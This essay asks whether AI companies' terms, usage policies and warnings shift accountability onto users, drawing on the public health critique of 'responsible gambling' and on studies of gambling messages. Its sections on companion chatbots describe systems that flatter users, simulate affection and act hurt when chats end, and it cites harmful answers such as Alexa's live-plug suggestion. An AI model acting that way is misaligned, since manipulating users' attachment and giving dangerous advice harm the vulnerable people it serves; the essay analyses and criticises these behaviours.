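# Does framing AI harms as user responsibility shift accountability away from product design?

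## What it would mean to shift responsibility from a product to its users

Companies that sell products with known risks often ask their customers to take care. Online betting adverts in Australia used to end with the words "Gamble responsibly", a warning that *Gambling warning messages set to be toughened up*, a report by the Australian public broadcaster SBS, called familiar. Similarly, individual users of ChatGPT agree under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) that any use of what the chatbot produces is "at your sole risk".

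Both messages concern the customer's conduct, and neither mentions how the company built the product. Public health researchers have objected to this focus in gambling for years. The Reno model, a 2004 framework, set out "responsible gambling" as policy for industry and governments. It tries to prevent harm mainly by informing gamblers and asking them to control themselves. *The 'responsible gambling' mantra does nothing to prevent harm*, a polemic in Monash Lens, argues that this approach blames people for getting into trouble and deflects attention from how addictive many of the products are. *Charting a path towards a public health approach for gambling harm prevention* (Price, Hilbrecht and Billi, 2021) traces the rival view, which counts the design of the games among the causes of harm.

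The same objection may apply to AI companies. By asking users to check answers and follow rules, they may draw attention away from product design, which includes how they train a model, its default behavior, interface, safeguards and age checks, and when they release it.

The comparison between an advertising slogan and a contract clause is loose, because only the clause has legal force. A slogan reaches millions of viewers, but it can only shift responsibility by changing what they think. A company can invoke a contract clause in a dispute, so the clause can affect who pays even if, as is common, the user never read it.

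### Terms of service, usage policies and warnings

Terms of service are the contract a user accepts, including disclaimers and limits on the company's liability. OpenAI treats use of its services as agreement to its terms. A usage policy is the company's list of what users may not do with the product. A warning is a notice inside the product, typically a line near the text box about possible mistakes.

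All three have ordinary purposes, even for a company that isn't trying to avoid blame. A company that wants to cut off a fraudster needs a rule the fraudster has broken, so OpenAI reserves the right to suspend accounts for breach of its terms, and it repeats the threat in its *Usage policies* (2026). Warnings also have a legal basis. Product liability law in the United States and many other countries requires makers to warn buyers about dangers that the makers know about, or should know about, and that would not be obvious to a buyer.

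Warnings that a language model makes errors are also true. The model generates text by estimating what is likely to come next, and some of that text will be false no matter how carefully the company trains the model. A user who knows this can decide which answers to check.

### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsibility" can mean several relations between a person and a harm, and much of the argument about AI switches between them. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish four: having caused a harm, being to blame for it, owing compensation for it, and having the task of preventing the next one.

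The conditions for responsibility depend on whether it means causation, blame, compensation or prevention. Porter and colleagues count a party as a cause if its conduct was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for the harm, even if it was not the main cause. Blame also requires that the party had a real choice about causing the harm, could have foreseen it, and fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe each other. Compensation depends on the law. In negligence, the injured person must show that the other side owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a harm of the kind the duty covers. Ryan et al. (2024), who apply the same scheme to safety-critical AI in *What's my role?*, stress that causing a harm does not necessarily make a party legally responsible for it. A party can be responsible for preventing future harm without having done anything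 wrong.

An invented case shows how these can differ. Nora asks a general-purpose chatbot how to preserve green beans in jars, and it gives her a boiling-water method. Boiling water is not hot enough to kill the spores that cause botulism, so safe recipes for low-acid vegetables call for a pressure canner. Nora has read the warning under the text box that answers may contain errors, but she does not look the method up. She eats the beans and spends a month in hospital. The company's tests had shown that the model often gave this method, and its managers released the model anyway.

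Nora and the company both caused the illness, since a correct answer from the chatbot or a quick check by Nora would have prevented it. Both are plausibly to blame. Nora could have found an official canning guide in five minutes. But the managers seem more to blame, because they knew about this particular mistake, while Nora knew only that chatbots make mistakes.

Suppose a court values Nora's loss at $50,000 and puts her share of the fault at 20%. Comparative fault reduces an injured person's compensation by that person's share of the fault, so the company would pay $40,000 and Nora would bear the remaining $10,000. If the court instead let the "sole risk" clause defeat her claim, she would bear all $50,000.

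Nora can check her next recipe, but only the company can change the answer that everyone else will get. Sharing a task also carries a risk, and Ryan et al. mention duplication among the ways a role can fail. Perhaps neither party will deal with errors if the company counts on users to catch them and users count on the company to have removed them.

So a user can bear some responsibility without the company bearing any less. Nora's carelessness doesn't change what the managers knew or did. Kiener makes the general argument in *AI and Responsibility*, using the example of a developer and a user who each contribute to a self-driving car crash. Someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, a distinction Kiener borrows from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who writes that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie".

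When neither contribution would have been enough alone to cause the harm, as in Nora's kitchen, some philosophers hold that each party's responsibility is proportionate to its causal contribution. Kiener accepts that the degree of responsibility may vary but argues that everyone who contributed still has to answer for the whole harm and explain themselves to the person they hurt.

Unlike blame, compensation can literally be shifted, because Nora's $50,000 is a fixed sum and every dollar the company avoids paying falls on her, her insurer or the public. Talk of shifting blame at best describes how people think. People may well treat blame as a fixed total, and if they do, a message that makes users look more responsible will make the company look less responsible, even if that reasoning is wrong.

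Responsibility can be divided unfairly even when the person nearest the accident was at fault. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle was driving itself when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Porter and colleagues accept that the safety driver was negligent, but they object that the driver alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. They use the existing term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a wider failure, as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The parallel with chatbots is partial, since a safety driver is employed to watch the road and Nora has no such job. If anything, that difference makes it harder to justify leaving all the responsibility with her.

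### Four questions, and what would answer them

A shift in accountability means that one party bears more of it, and another less, than they would have without the message. The claim that AI companies shift accountability onto users therefore divides into four questions, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Question | An observation that would support the claim | An observation that would count against it |
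|---|---|---|
| Text: do companies assign responsibility to users? | Company documents give users the checking and the risk, and commit the company to nothing specific about the product. | The same documents commit the company to particular safeguards, in words that a user or regulator could hold it to. |
| Belief: do audiences accept it? | People who see the warning blame the company less for the same harm than people who do not see it. | People who see the warning blame the company just as much, even if they also blame the user. |
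| Design: does pressure on the product fall? | After a company issues a warning, it or its regulator drops a product change that was otherwise on the way. | Product changes arrive as soon with the warning as without it. |
| Loss: who bears the cost of harm? | Courts or arbitrators cut or refuse compensation because the user ignored a warning or broke the terms. | The company pays in full in spite of its terms. |

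Responsibility can shift to users in a contract's wording, in public opinion, or in who bears the loss, and a shift in one does not guarantee a shift in the others. A company might write the harshest terms in its industry and find that the public still blames it. Courts might refuse to enforce a clause, so that the company pays for losses the text assigns to users. A clause could also shift losses to users without changing public opinion, if injured people read "sole risk", assume they have no claim and never see a lawyer. Court records would not show those cases.

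The question about text is the easiest to answer but the least informative. A single page can place responsibility on both users and the company. OpenAI's usage policies, for example, call responsible use "a shared priority" and then describe the company's own monitoring. Wording can also be out of date. Microsoft's terms for its Copilot assistant described it as "for entertainment purposes only", and ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* reports that the company has confirmed this needs updating. Design and loss matter most, because they determine whether more users get hurt and who pays for harm already done. They are also the hardest to study, because researchers would need to know what would have happened if the company had published no warning.

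### Why a warning alone proves nothing

Two companies might publish warnings about their models' errors for different reasons. One is careful, tests its model and tells users about the errors it could not remove, because users need the information and the law requires it. The other wants users to take the blame for errors it chose not to remove, and it publishes a warning because doing so costs little and may help in court.

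An observer learns little about a company's motives from a warning, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose the observer initially thinks a company is as likely to be deflecting responsibility as to be careful, and that 99 in 100 deflecting companies would publish a warning, compared with 98 in 100 careful ones. Seeing the warning should raise the observer's probability of deflection from 50% to about 50.3%. Now suppose the company repairs a dangerous answer within a week of finding it, and that 60 in 100 careful companies would do this, compared with 10 in 100 deflecting ones. The repair should lower the probability of deflection to about 14%. Evidence about motive has to come from conduct that would differ between the two kinds of company, and most of that conduct concerns the product.

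The content of a warning can tell an observer a little more about a company's motives than its existence does. From March 2023, Australia replaced "Gamble responsibly" with lines meant to make gamblers consider whether a bet is worth the loss, according to Griffith University's *Will new gamble responsibly taglines impact gambling behaviour* (2023). One of them, which appears in DLGSC's *Changes to online gambling harm advertising* (2025), a Western Australian government notice, is "Chances are you're about to lose." Unlike the old instruction to the customer, this line is a fact about the product, and it is awkward for the seller. It would have been some evidence of good faith if a bookmaker had volunteered it, but governments imposed it, so it reveals nothing about bookmakers' motives. An AI company would be giving a similar warning if it told Nora how often its model gets canning instructions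 wrong, rather than only that it makes mistakes, as the usual notice does.

A company's motive for issuing a warning is separate from the warning's effect. A regulator could conclude from a careful company's honest warning that the problem was under control, and a cynical company's warning could fail to persuade anyone. Three of the four questions, those about belief, design and loss, concern effects, so a researcher can answer them without knowing what anyone at the company intended.

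### Three kinds of case

Arguments about user responsibility often treat situations that have little in common as the same, and company rules encourage this. OpenAI forbids "any illegal, harmful, or abusive activity". That phrase plainly covers a fraudster and, on a broad reading, a distressed person who hurts nobody else.

In the first kind of case, the product harms its own user. Kiener's example is Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which gave a ten-year-old girl an instruction to touch a live plug with a penny. It is hard to see how a ten-year-old could be expected to "use responsibly". The lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, also belongs here. The gambling comparison fits these cases best, because the product may be affecting the same person who is supposed to exercise control.

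Users can also harm other people with the product. Someone who clones a stranger's voice to defraud a pensioner is to blame for the fraud, and a usage policy that says so does not shift responsibility improperly. But the pensioner never accepted any terms. Porter and colleagues note that contractual duties are, except in very limited cases, owed only to the contracting parties, so a "sole risk" clause does not by itself answer the victim's claim. The company may also still have the task of designing against foreseeable misuse, meaning use that violates its instructions but that it could have expected.

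Nora's case is the third kind, where a user relies on a wrong answer. The argument for user responsibility has force here, at least for adults who have the means to check. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes Brenda Leong, a lawyer who thinks people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is not their lawyer or doctor. That is compatible with her other view, that OpenAI's terms are an open attempt to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user.

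How much checking a company can fairly ask of users depends on who they are. Porter and colleagues propose that a task should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with the person's other duties. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a cited judgment exists. But a patient who asks about a rare drug interaction because no doctor is available may have no way to check the answer, so telling that patient to verify it would not meet the requirement that a task be achievable.

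A product's design also affects how well its users can take on this responsibility. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, points out that conversational interfaces invite people to treat a system's output as if a person had produced it, which can lower their guard even when they know that the system understands nothing. A company that builds such an interface and then asks users for constant vigilance makes that request harder to meet. Professionals face this problem too. Porter and colleagues describe clinicians who serve as the final safeguard on an AI recommendation, in hospitals that may encourage them to defer to the system, and who risk bearing all of the liability when the recommendation is wrong.

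## The public health case against responsible gambling, and how far it fits AI

Public health researchers have argued that gambling companies build products that weaken self-control and then ask customers to control themselves. They developed this argument mostly as an attack on the Reno model. How far it applies to AI depends on which parts of it are sound for gambling, and on whether chatbots resemble slot machines in the ways the argument requires.

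### What the Reno model assumes

The gambling researchers Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer built the responsible gambling framework on informed choice. Livingstone (2023), in *The End of 'Responsible Gambling'*, quotes their starting principle that "the ultimate decision to gamble resides with the individual and represents a choice". They added that people can make this decision properly only if they have a chance to learn about the product.

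Personal control follows from informed choice, so someone who knows the odds and risks should set a limit and keep to it. In a 2011 follow-up, Blaszczynski and colleagues wrote that informed gamblers "assume the burden of gambling responsibly".

The framework also assumes that most adults gamble without trouble and only a small minority come to harm. If so, it makes sense to reserve intensive help for problem gamblers and leave everyone else's entertainment alone. Its typical measures are signs, leaflets on how the games work, counseling, and self-exclusion schemes, in which gamblers ask a venue to turn them away.

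British figures in *Gambling and public health*, by Wardle, Reith and colleagues, seem to support the claim about scale. About 58% of adults had gambled in the past year, and about 0.7% were problem gamblers.

### How the message protects the machine

Livingstone first objects to the label "problem gambler". It separates a responsible majority from a few flawed consumers who cannot stop, so harm looks like the result of their defects. This obscures the possibility that a different machine would have harmed the same person less.

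If the problem is ignorance or poor self-control, the obvious responses are education and therapy. Governments can pay for these with a small charge on gambling profits, without requiring companies to change their products.

The design of gambling machines gets little attention. In *A public health approach to gambling regulation*, van Schalkwyk, Petticrew and colleagues (2021) cite research by the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll on how manufacturers design the machines for speed, length and intensity of play. They also describe a double standard of evidence, in which measures that threaten the business must meet very strict tests of proof, while governments accept industry-sponsored education without question. The industry also funds much of the research, and the researchers it funds tend to look for the cause of harm in gamblers. They compare this to the tobacco industry's support for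 genetic research, which offered explanations other than cigarettes for smokers' diseases.

The last part of the critique is financial, since a substantial share of gambling income comes from the heaviest users. If, hypothetically, 5% of customers provided half of a company's revenue, a limit that halved their losses would cut that revenue by a quarter, while a responsible gambling poster that changed nobody's behavior would not reduce it at all. Livingstone calls responsible gambling a "smokescreen" that keeps regulators away from the features that produce both the harm and the profit.

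Critics also dispute that the harm is confined to a small minority. Rates of problem gambling for the whole population include people who never use gambling machines. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues cite a study which found that over half of people who regularly play electronic gambling machines had a gambling problem or were at risk of one. People without a diagnosis can also lose money, sleep or a relationship. Wardle and colleagues cite Australian research in which up to 85% of gambling harm fell on people who did not count as problem gamblers.

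Gamblers who aren't problem gamblers can account for most of the total harm because there are many more of them. For example, if 10 problem gamblers each suffer 15 units of harm and 850 other gamblers each suffer 1 unit, the others account for 850 of the 1,000 units. But the result depends heavily on how much weight researchers give to mild harms, which are hard to measure.

The critique is weakest on causation. Livingstone, and van Schalkwyk and colleagues, both show convincingly that governments have talked about individuals and funded education. It is harder to show that governments would have regulated gambling machines sooner without the responsible gambling message. In 2010 Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommended a limit of A$1 per bet on the machines, but governments had not adopted it by 2017. The responsible gambling message may have helped defeat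 the limit. But governments also collect a lot of tax from the machines, and the industry lobbies directly, so the limit might have failed anyway.

### What the model's defenders get right

Blaszczynski, Ladouceur and Shaffer reply that critics have misread them. The three wrote that governments have final responsibility for consumer protection law, and that companies have a duty to minimize harm. The 2011 follow-up even included a request that companies not develop products that encourage excessive gambling.

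The reply is correct that the Reno model, as written, does not make the gambler solely responsible. But the critique is mainly about how governments and companies used the model, which passages in journal articles can't show. The wording is also less balanced than the reply suggests, since much of the responsibility it gives the industry is to inform gamblers.

The three researchers also argue that addiction does not reside in the product. Most gamblers never become addicted, and by their account the share of Americans with a gambling disorder has stayed near 0.6% since the 1970s, even though gambling has become far more widespread. This is good evidence against the view that machines addict whoever plays them, but it does not show that all products are equally risky. A stable rate can also hide a lot of new harm. Wardle and colleagues describe Australian research in which half of all problem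 gamblers were newly identified cases, so many people were developing a problem while others recovered.

Defenders of the responsible gambling model also reply that gamblers, including many who report harm, say they hold themselves responsible. This is weak evidence for the model, because critics would expect the same answer if years of responsible gambling messages had persuaded people.

The best point made by defenders of responsible gambling may be that measures aimed at individuals are compatible with measures aimed at products. A country can fund counseling and also slow down its slot machines. Wardle and colleagues agree that a prevention strategy should include help for people at high risk. The two sides then disagree about whether one kind of measure displaces the other in practice, which neither can settle by argument.

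The dispute is partly about values. Blaszczynski, Ladouceur and Shaffer worry about a paternalism that restricts everyone to protect a few. van Schalkwyk and colleagues answer that policy should give priority to those most at risk, rather than average its effects across those who gain and those who lose. The worry about paternalism has some force against a ban, but much less against removing a feature that misleads players, such as lights and music that celebrate a "win" of 40 cents on a $1 bet, because the feature itself interferes with informed choice.

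All three of the model's creators have declared funding from gambling companies or lotteries. This is a reason to examine their choice of evidence more closely, but their point about compatibility rests on logic, so it does not depend on who funded them.

Delfabbro, Parke and colleagues (2021) take a middle position in *Safer by design*. They accept that focusing narrowly on individuals is inadequate, and that harm comes from an interaction between the person, the surroundings and the product. In studies that control for people's other gambling, lotteries generally rank among the least risky products and slot machines among the most risky. The riskier products tend to combine fast, continuous play with variable prizes and with choices or information that exploit players' weaknesses.

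Three of the paper's five authors were affiliated with Playtech, a gambling technology company. Their admission that products matter is more credible because it runs against their employer's interest. Their call for gradual reform and close collaboration with industry deserves more suspicion, although they have a reasonable argument for it. Researchers who cannot observe real customers have to rely on surveys and short laboratory games, often with students, which reveal little about how a single feature affects a regular player over several years.

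Delfabbro and colleagues also mention a case that counts against the smokescreen theory. British bookmakers paid for a nationwide player protection program while they were fighting a cut in the maximum stake on their betting machines, but the cut to £2 still went ahead. So a company that offers an individual remedy in the hope of avoiding regulation can still be regulated.

### Individual and system frames

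The behavioral scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein extended the argument beyond gambling in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). A policymaker using what they call the i-frame treats a social problem as a matter of individual behavior and tries to change that behavior with information (such as a leaflet about quitting smoking), reminders or small nudges. A policymaker using the s-frame changes the rules or products that people live with, for example by taxing cigarettes.

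Chater and Loewenstein worked on individual remedies for about two decades and came to think this was a mistake. The remedies had disappointingly small effects. The two researchers also came to believe that their work drew attention and support away from system remedies, and that companies have long promoted the individual frame to avoid regulation and taxes.

Critics thought this went too far, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called it a "conspiracy theory". Chater and Loewenstein respond in *Where next for behavioral public policy?* that their account requires no secret coordination, because each company can work out for itself which publicity and lobbying will protect its profits. That seems right, but an incentive to deflect regulation does not prove that a particular message was meant to do so or succeeded. Chater and Loewenstein themselves write that companies are "presumably" hoping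 for this effect.

Two other commentators, Johnson and Dana, warn that a bad regulation can do far more damage than a bad nudge. Chater and Loewenstein accept this and add that the worst regulations are often written by powerful interests. This makes it harder to rely on system-level remedies when the industry has every reason to shape them.

Chater and Loewenstein distinguish two views of why a problem has lasted, and much depends on which one applies. The good-faith view is that everyone would like to solve the problem but nobody knows how. The conflictual view is that people know roughly what would work, but those who would lose money prevent it. Chater and Loewenstein give smoking as a fairly clear example of conflict, because governments knew early on that taxes and bans would reduce smoking.

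AI companies have both sorts of problem. Errors that survive careful training fit the good-faith view. But a company knows how to stop a chatbot from telling a user that it missed them. If the company lets the chatbot keep saying this while advising the user to take breaks, the conflictual view becomes much more plausible.

### Where a chatbot resembles a slot machine

Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, are the AI products that most closely resemble gambling machines. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares them with novels and video games. A novel ends, and most games have levels or missions where a player can easily stop. A chatbot is available at any hour, in a window that looks like a text conversation with a friend, and has no set end point. The similarity to continuous play on a gambling machine is fairly strong.

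Voinea and colleagues think that people who use AI companions are mostly playing a game of make-believe and know it. One woman who had set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend did not believe he was real but said that "the effects that he has on my life are real". Companies weaken the boundary between the game and ordinary life by building chatbots that remember past conversations, flatter the user and express something like affection. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) similarly argues that some chatbots exploit attachment and guilt by simulating investment in a relationship.

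On this account, users can be deeply affected by a chatbot that they already know is fictional, so reminding them should not help much. Voinea and colleagues nevertheless recommend more reminders like the one from Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, which puts a notice in the text box that everything its characters say is made up. Their other proposals, such as limits on memory and on first-person language, fit their theory better because they change the experience itself.

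There is still less evidence that these features cause addiction than there is for slot machines. *Frictionless Love* (2026), an analysis of 248,830 Reddit posts, found benefits as well as signs resembling behavioral addiction, which varied with the companion's role. But people who post about their companions on Reddit are not a random sample, and lonely people may both seek out companions and use them heavily. In Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026), a researcher who thinks the evidence for addictive properties is strong acknowledges that generative AI is not formally recognized as addictive and that some colleagues prefer the term "problematic use".

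AI also resembles gambling in who gets hurt. Voinea and colleagues identify children, teenagers and people with insecure attachment as more likely to confuse the fiction with reality. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That share resembles the Reno model's small minority, but Hilbert (2026) calculates in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that it amounts to 630,000 of 900 million weekly users.

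Many of the people in that number would be ill even if ChatGPT did not exist, so it is not a count of people the product has harmed. But it does mean that OpenAI should expect a great many vulnerable users every week. The percentage is also open to the objection that critics make to gambling statistics, since most of the people in the denominator are asking about recipes or spreadsheets. The rate could be much higher among people who spend hours a day with an AI companion.

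The companies are in the best position to find out, because they hold the usage data. A casino likewise knows much more about its machines than any player does. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a study of public attitudes, quotes a participant who thought users were responsible for understanding a model's limitations. The study suggests that this may be asking too much, because most companies publish little clear information about those limitations. The Reno model itself supports the critics here, because it makes the user's responsibility depend on an opportunity to be informed. A general notice that answers may contain mistakes does very little to inform users.

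Still, an AI company knows less about its product than a casino knows about its slot machines, because someone set the machines' odds, while a developer has to find a model's failures by testing it. Not knowing about a failure is a better excuse when nobody could have predicted it than when the company didn't look for it. According to *The AI Genie Phenomenon*, AI companies rarely define addiction in measurable terms or monitor it on their platforms.

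### Where the resemblance fails

A slot machine's house edge is the fixed share of each bet that players lose on average. If a machine pays back 90 cents on the dollar, someone who makes 600 one-dollar bets in an hour will lose $60 on average. Players can reduce this average loss only by betting less, not by playing more attentively.

Chatbot users can reduce their risk by checking answers. If 5 in 100 answers to a certain kind of question are dangerously wrong, and a quick check catches four of those five, a user who always checks cuts the risk from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100 and still benefits from the other answers. It is therefore reasonable to ask that user to be careful in a way that it isn't for a slot machine player.

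The house edge also ties a gambling company's income directly to its customers' losses, whereas an AI company earns nothing when a chatbot's mistake puts a user in the hospital. On a flat subscription, a user who talks for an extra hour uses more computing power without paying more. Companies still have an incentive to maximize engagement, because attached users keep paying and a company that sells advertising can show them more ads. Voinea and colleagues infer from such incentives that companies blur fiction and reality on purpose. This is plausible, but they do not support it with internal documents like those that exposed the tobacco industry.

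General-purpose chatbots also differ from gambling in how useful they are. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues regard gambling as an industry that moves money from poor people to rich ones without creating wealth, and on that view society loses little by restricting it. People use chatbots to write code, translate letters and study. A rule that cut everyone's use by half would take away much of that benefit, even if it prevented some harm.

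But this argument is a stronger defense of the product as a whole than of particular features. Someone debugging a spreadsheet gains nothing from a chatbot that acts hurt when the conversation ends. Regulators could require companies to remove this behavior without taking away much that people value.

The gambling critique defends customers against the charge that they caused their own suffering. It was not made for people who deliberately abuse a product, such as fraudsters who use AI to clone voices. Describing their fraud as a product of the environment would understate their responsibility. Gambling has a partial equivalent in criminals who launder money through gambling machines. Nobody objects to blaming these criminals, but regulators can also ask why the machines accept so much cash.

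### A product that its maker can watch and change

Voinea and colleagues argue that AI companies have more responsibility for harms than novelists or game developers, largely because they can monitor and change their products faster after release. They use a deliberately modest standard, under which an agent is responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it. Novelists rarely meet those conditions after publication. Goethe, for example, could not revise the copies of *The Sorrows of Young Werther* that readers had already bought, even after reports that young men were imitating the hero's suicide. Game developers meet the conditions to some degree, because they can track how people play and issue updates. AI companies can analyze conversations as they happen and add safeguards within days.

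Voinea and colleagues think companies can foresee the kinds of harm that will occur, and this seems right even if users have more control over a chatbot than readers have over a novel. Users write half the conversation, and Voinea and colleagues accept that this makes any single exchange hard to predict. But a company can know that some teenagers will grow dependent on a companion chatbot without knowing which ones.

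AI companies' ability to intervene makes their inaction harder to excuse, but it also weakens the case against individual remedies. Critics of responsible gambling often have in mind a machine that stays the same while its users receive advice. A chatbot can respond to one person's distress by changing its tone, ending a role-play or suggesting a helpline, which is partly a change to the product and partly help for an individual. Online betting companies can do something similar with algorithms that detect risky play. Wardle and colleagues think such tools have a place but cannot replace rules on how products are designed, sold and advertised.

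Many users would resent the intrusion of a system that monitors every conversation for signs of distress, and Voinea and colleagues acknowledge that automated tools misread sarcasm and idioms. Their argument also applies poorly to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot see conversations with the downloaded copies or update them.

Companies may have no reason to fix a product even when they can. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction and the loss of skills through AI use, identifies no clear incentive for companies to adopt technical measures against either. Lawsuits might provide one. The Claims Journal essay complains that everyone involved currently assumes the problem belongs to somebody else. It gives roles to governments, researchers and user groups, but assigns the most important one to the companies. The Reno model also divides responsibility widely,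 so it runs the same risk that each party will leave the problem to the others.

### Dividing responsibility by layers

Hilbert tries to make the division more exact by separating five layers of human decisions behind anything an AI system produces. Someone chooses the objective the system will optimize. A developer selects the training data and shapes the model's behavior. A deployer, often a different company, chooses the audience, the instructions and the safeguards. A user writes the prompt. Finally, those who operate or use the system have a duty to notice harm and respond to it. At each layer, responsibility depends on how specifically people intended the result and on what they knew or should have known.

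A warning can shift responsibility in some circumstances. Hilbert imagines a die that causes damage if the same number comes up five times in a row, which is unlikely but predictable. A clear warning might be enough to make the person who keeps rolling responsible. A language model is like a die with so many sides that nobody can list every bad result. Hilbert therefore asks whether the company disclosed the categories of harm it knew about, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced those harms.

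Users can also bear more of the responsibility when their instructions largely determine a harmful output, or when they get around reasonable safeguards. The company remains partly responsible if those safeguards were inadequate.

The example of the die works because the person rolling it can stop. Someone who is losing control may read a perfect warning and roll again, which is the gambling critics' long-standing objection to informed choice. Hilbert's test of alternative designs is therefore a better guide than the warning in cases of compulsive use. The layers also do not settle how large each party's share of responsibility should be, which Hilbert lists as an unsolved problem when several companies contribute to one system. Because injured people can rarely see inside a model to prove what went wrong, Hilbert suggests that courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind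 of harm, and make the company prove that it took adequate care. That would give the company's share of responsibility legal force, which the Reno model never did for the gambling industry's share.

### Which cases the analogy fits

The analogy with gambling is strongest for products that harm their own users through prolonged engagement. A teenager who cannot stop using a companion chatbot is much like a gambler at a machine designed for continuous play. The company chose the features, can see the pattern of use and has a financial interest in continued use. Advice to use the chatbot in moderation relies on self-control, which the product may be weakening. The analogy adds little when a single dangerous answer could injure a child, as when Alexa suggested touching a live plug, because the company's responsibility there has nothing to do with compulsive use.

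The public health case is weakest for deliberate misuse, because a user who breaks a usage policy by committing fraud is rightly blamed. Only the general point that prevention may work better at the source still applies. A company that can cheaply make voice cloning harder to abuse has a reason to do so, however guilty the fraudster is.

Mistaken reliance falls between these, and where it falls depends on whether the user could have checked. Nora could have checked her canning method without losing anything, an option a slot machine player doesn't have. For a patient with no doctor to ask, the warning works more like "gamble responsibly", because the patient can avoid the risk only by giving up the product.

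## Trials, documents and interviews on responsible gambling messages

Critics of responsible gambling would have a weaker case if its messages greatly reduced gambling, because a government that relied on them instead of regulating slot machines could at least say that they protected people. Researchers have tested whether the messages do protect people. Others have studied what the industry said about one of its campaigns, and whom gamblers blame for harm.

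### Slogans tested with real money

For several years until October 2021, the main responsible gambling slogan of British gambling companies was "When the fun stops, stop". *Impact of the "when the fun stops, stop" gambling message* (Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) tested the slogan in three online experiments on British adults who already did the type of gambling being studied. Participants received money that they could bet or keep, so losing a bet meant losing money they could have kept.

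In the first experiment, 506 people could accept or reject small football bets. Those who saw the slogan accepted 41.3% of the bets, compared with 37.8% among those who did not. This gap could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.15), but there was no sign that the slogan reduced betting.

According to the team's slides, *No credible evidence that UK safer gambling messages reduce gambling*, the industry objected that the stakes were too low, that people were not betting their own money, and that the slogan had appeared without its usual logos. In response, the team ran two larger experiments using the industry's own version of the message, in which participants could bet a £3 bonus they had earned in an earlier task. In the first, about 1,500 people could play online roulette. The 501 who saw the slogan in yellow bet 3.64% more of their available money than the 499 who saw no slogan, while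 a black-and-white version made no credible difference. In the second, about 1,000 people could bet on football, and the slogan again made no credible difference.

The result for the yellow slogan is only weak evidence that the message backfires. Newall and colleagues call an effect credible when the range of values they consider 95% likely excludes zero, and here the range was 0.00% to 7.27%. They also made several comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely. With six independent comparisons and no real effects, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one passed such a test. The evidence that the slogan does not help much is stronger, because the largest effect in each experiment was toward more gambling.

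*Evaluation of the "take time to think" safer gambling message*, by Newall, Hayes and colleagues, tested the replacement slogan on 2,278 online gamblers in the UK. Each had earned £5 that they could keep or bet on roulette. One group saw no message, another saw "Take time to think" on the screen throughout, and a third also had to close a pop-up showing the slogan before playing. Among people who gambled, the average number of spins was 8.3 without the message and 7.6 with it on the screen. The pop-up group made almost as many spins as the group with no message, and none of these differences was credible. The slogan is meant to slow people down, but neither version credibly did so. The pop-up group took about half a second longer between spins.

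Both groups that saw the slogan bet about 2 percentage points less of their money, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points. The slogan may therefore have a small benefit, which Newall and colleagues estimate at 10 pence on a typical £5 stake. A campaign might also change habits over months, which a session of a few minutes cannot show.

A change to the game itself did have a credible effect. In an earlier roulette experiment with 1,002 people, some of the same researchers imposed a wait of at least 60 seconds between spins. The share of money bet fell by about 4.6 percentage points, and those who gambled made 1.6 fewer spins on average. This suggests the task can detect a real effect. But a minute's wait may be especially off-putting to someone completing a paid online study, so the effect could be smaller or larger among people gambling at home.

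### Messages that interrupt play

Pop-ups that appear mid-session have a better record than slogans. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 18 papers and estimated that pop-ups reduced gambling behavior, such as money spent or games played, by about half a standard deviation. If sessions averaged 40 spins with a standard deviation of 20, for example, that would mean about 10 fewer spins. The effect on beliefs, memory and awareness of time was slightly smaller.

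This does not contradict the result for "Take time to think", because Bjørseth and colleagues excluded pop-ups that appeared only before play. The messages they included halt the game, and some give players specific information, such as how close they are to a spending limit they set earlier. A message that halts the game is partly a change to the product, because it interrupts the continuous play that critics blame for harm. The usual AI notice is more like the slogan "Take time to think" than like these messages.

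The evidence for pop-ups also has gaps. Most of the 18 studies took place in laboratories, seven used university students, and only two followed participants afterwards, for one or two weeks. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a 2024 review, calls the evidence on generic pop-ups mixed. In one experiment it describes, players warned while winning made the fewest spins, but warnings did not slow players who were losing. This is a serious weakness, because people often get into trouble by trying to win back their losses.

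A message can also have a respectable average effect when very few people stop playing. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared 800,000 sessions on a real gambling site before a change to a pop-up message with 800,000 after it. The pop-up appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot games, or about an hour of play. The original message gave the number of games and asked whether the player wanted to continue. The new one added that few people play for so long, that the chance of winning does not increase with time, and that a break often helps. Among sessions that reached 1,000 games, the share that ended immediately rose from 0.67% to 1.39%.

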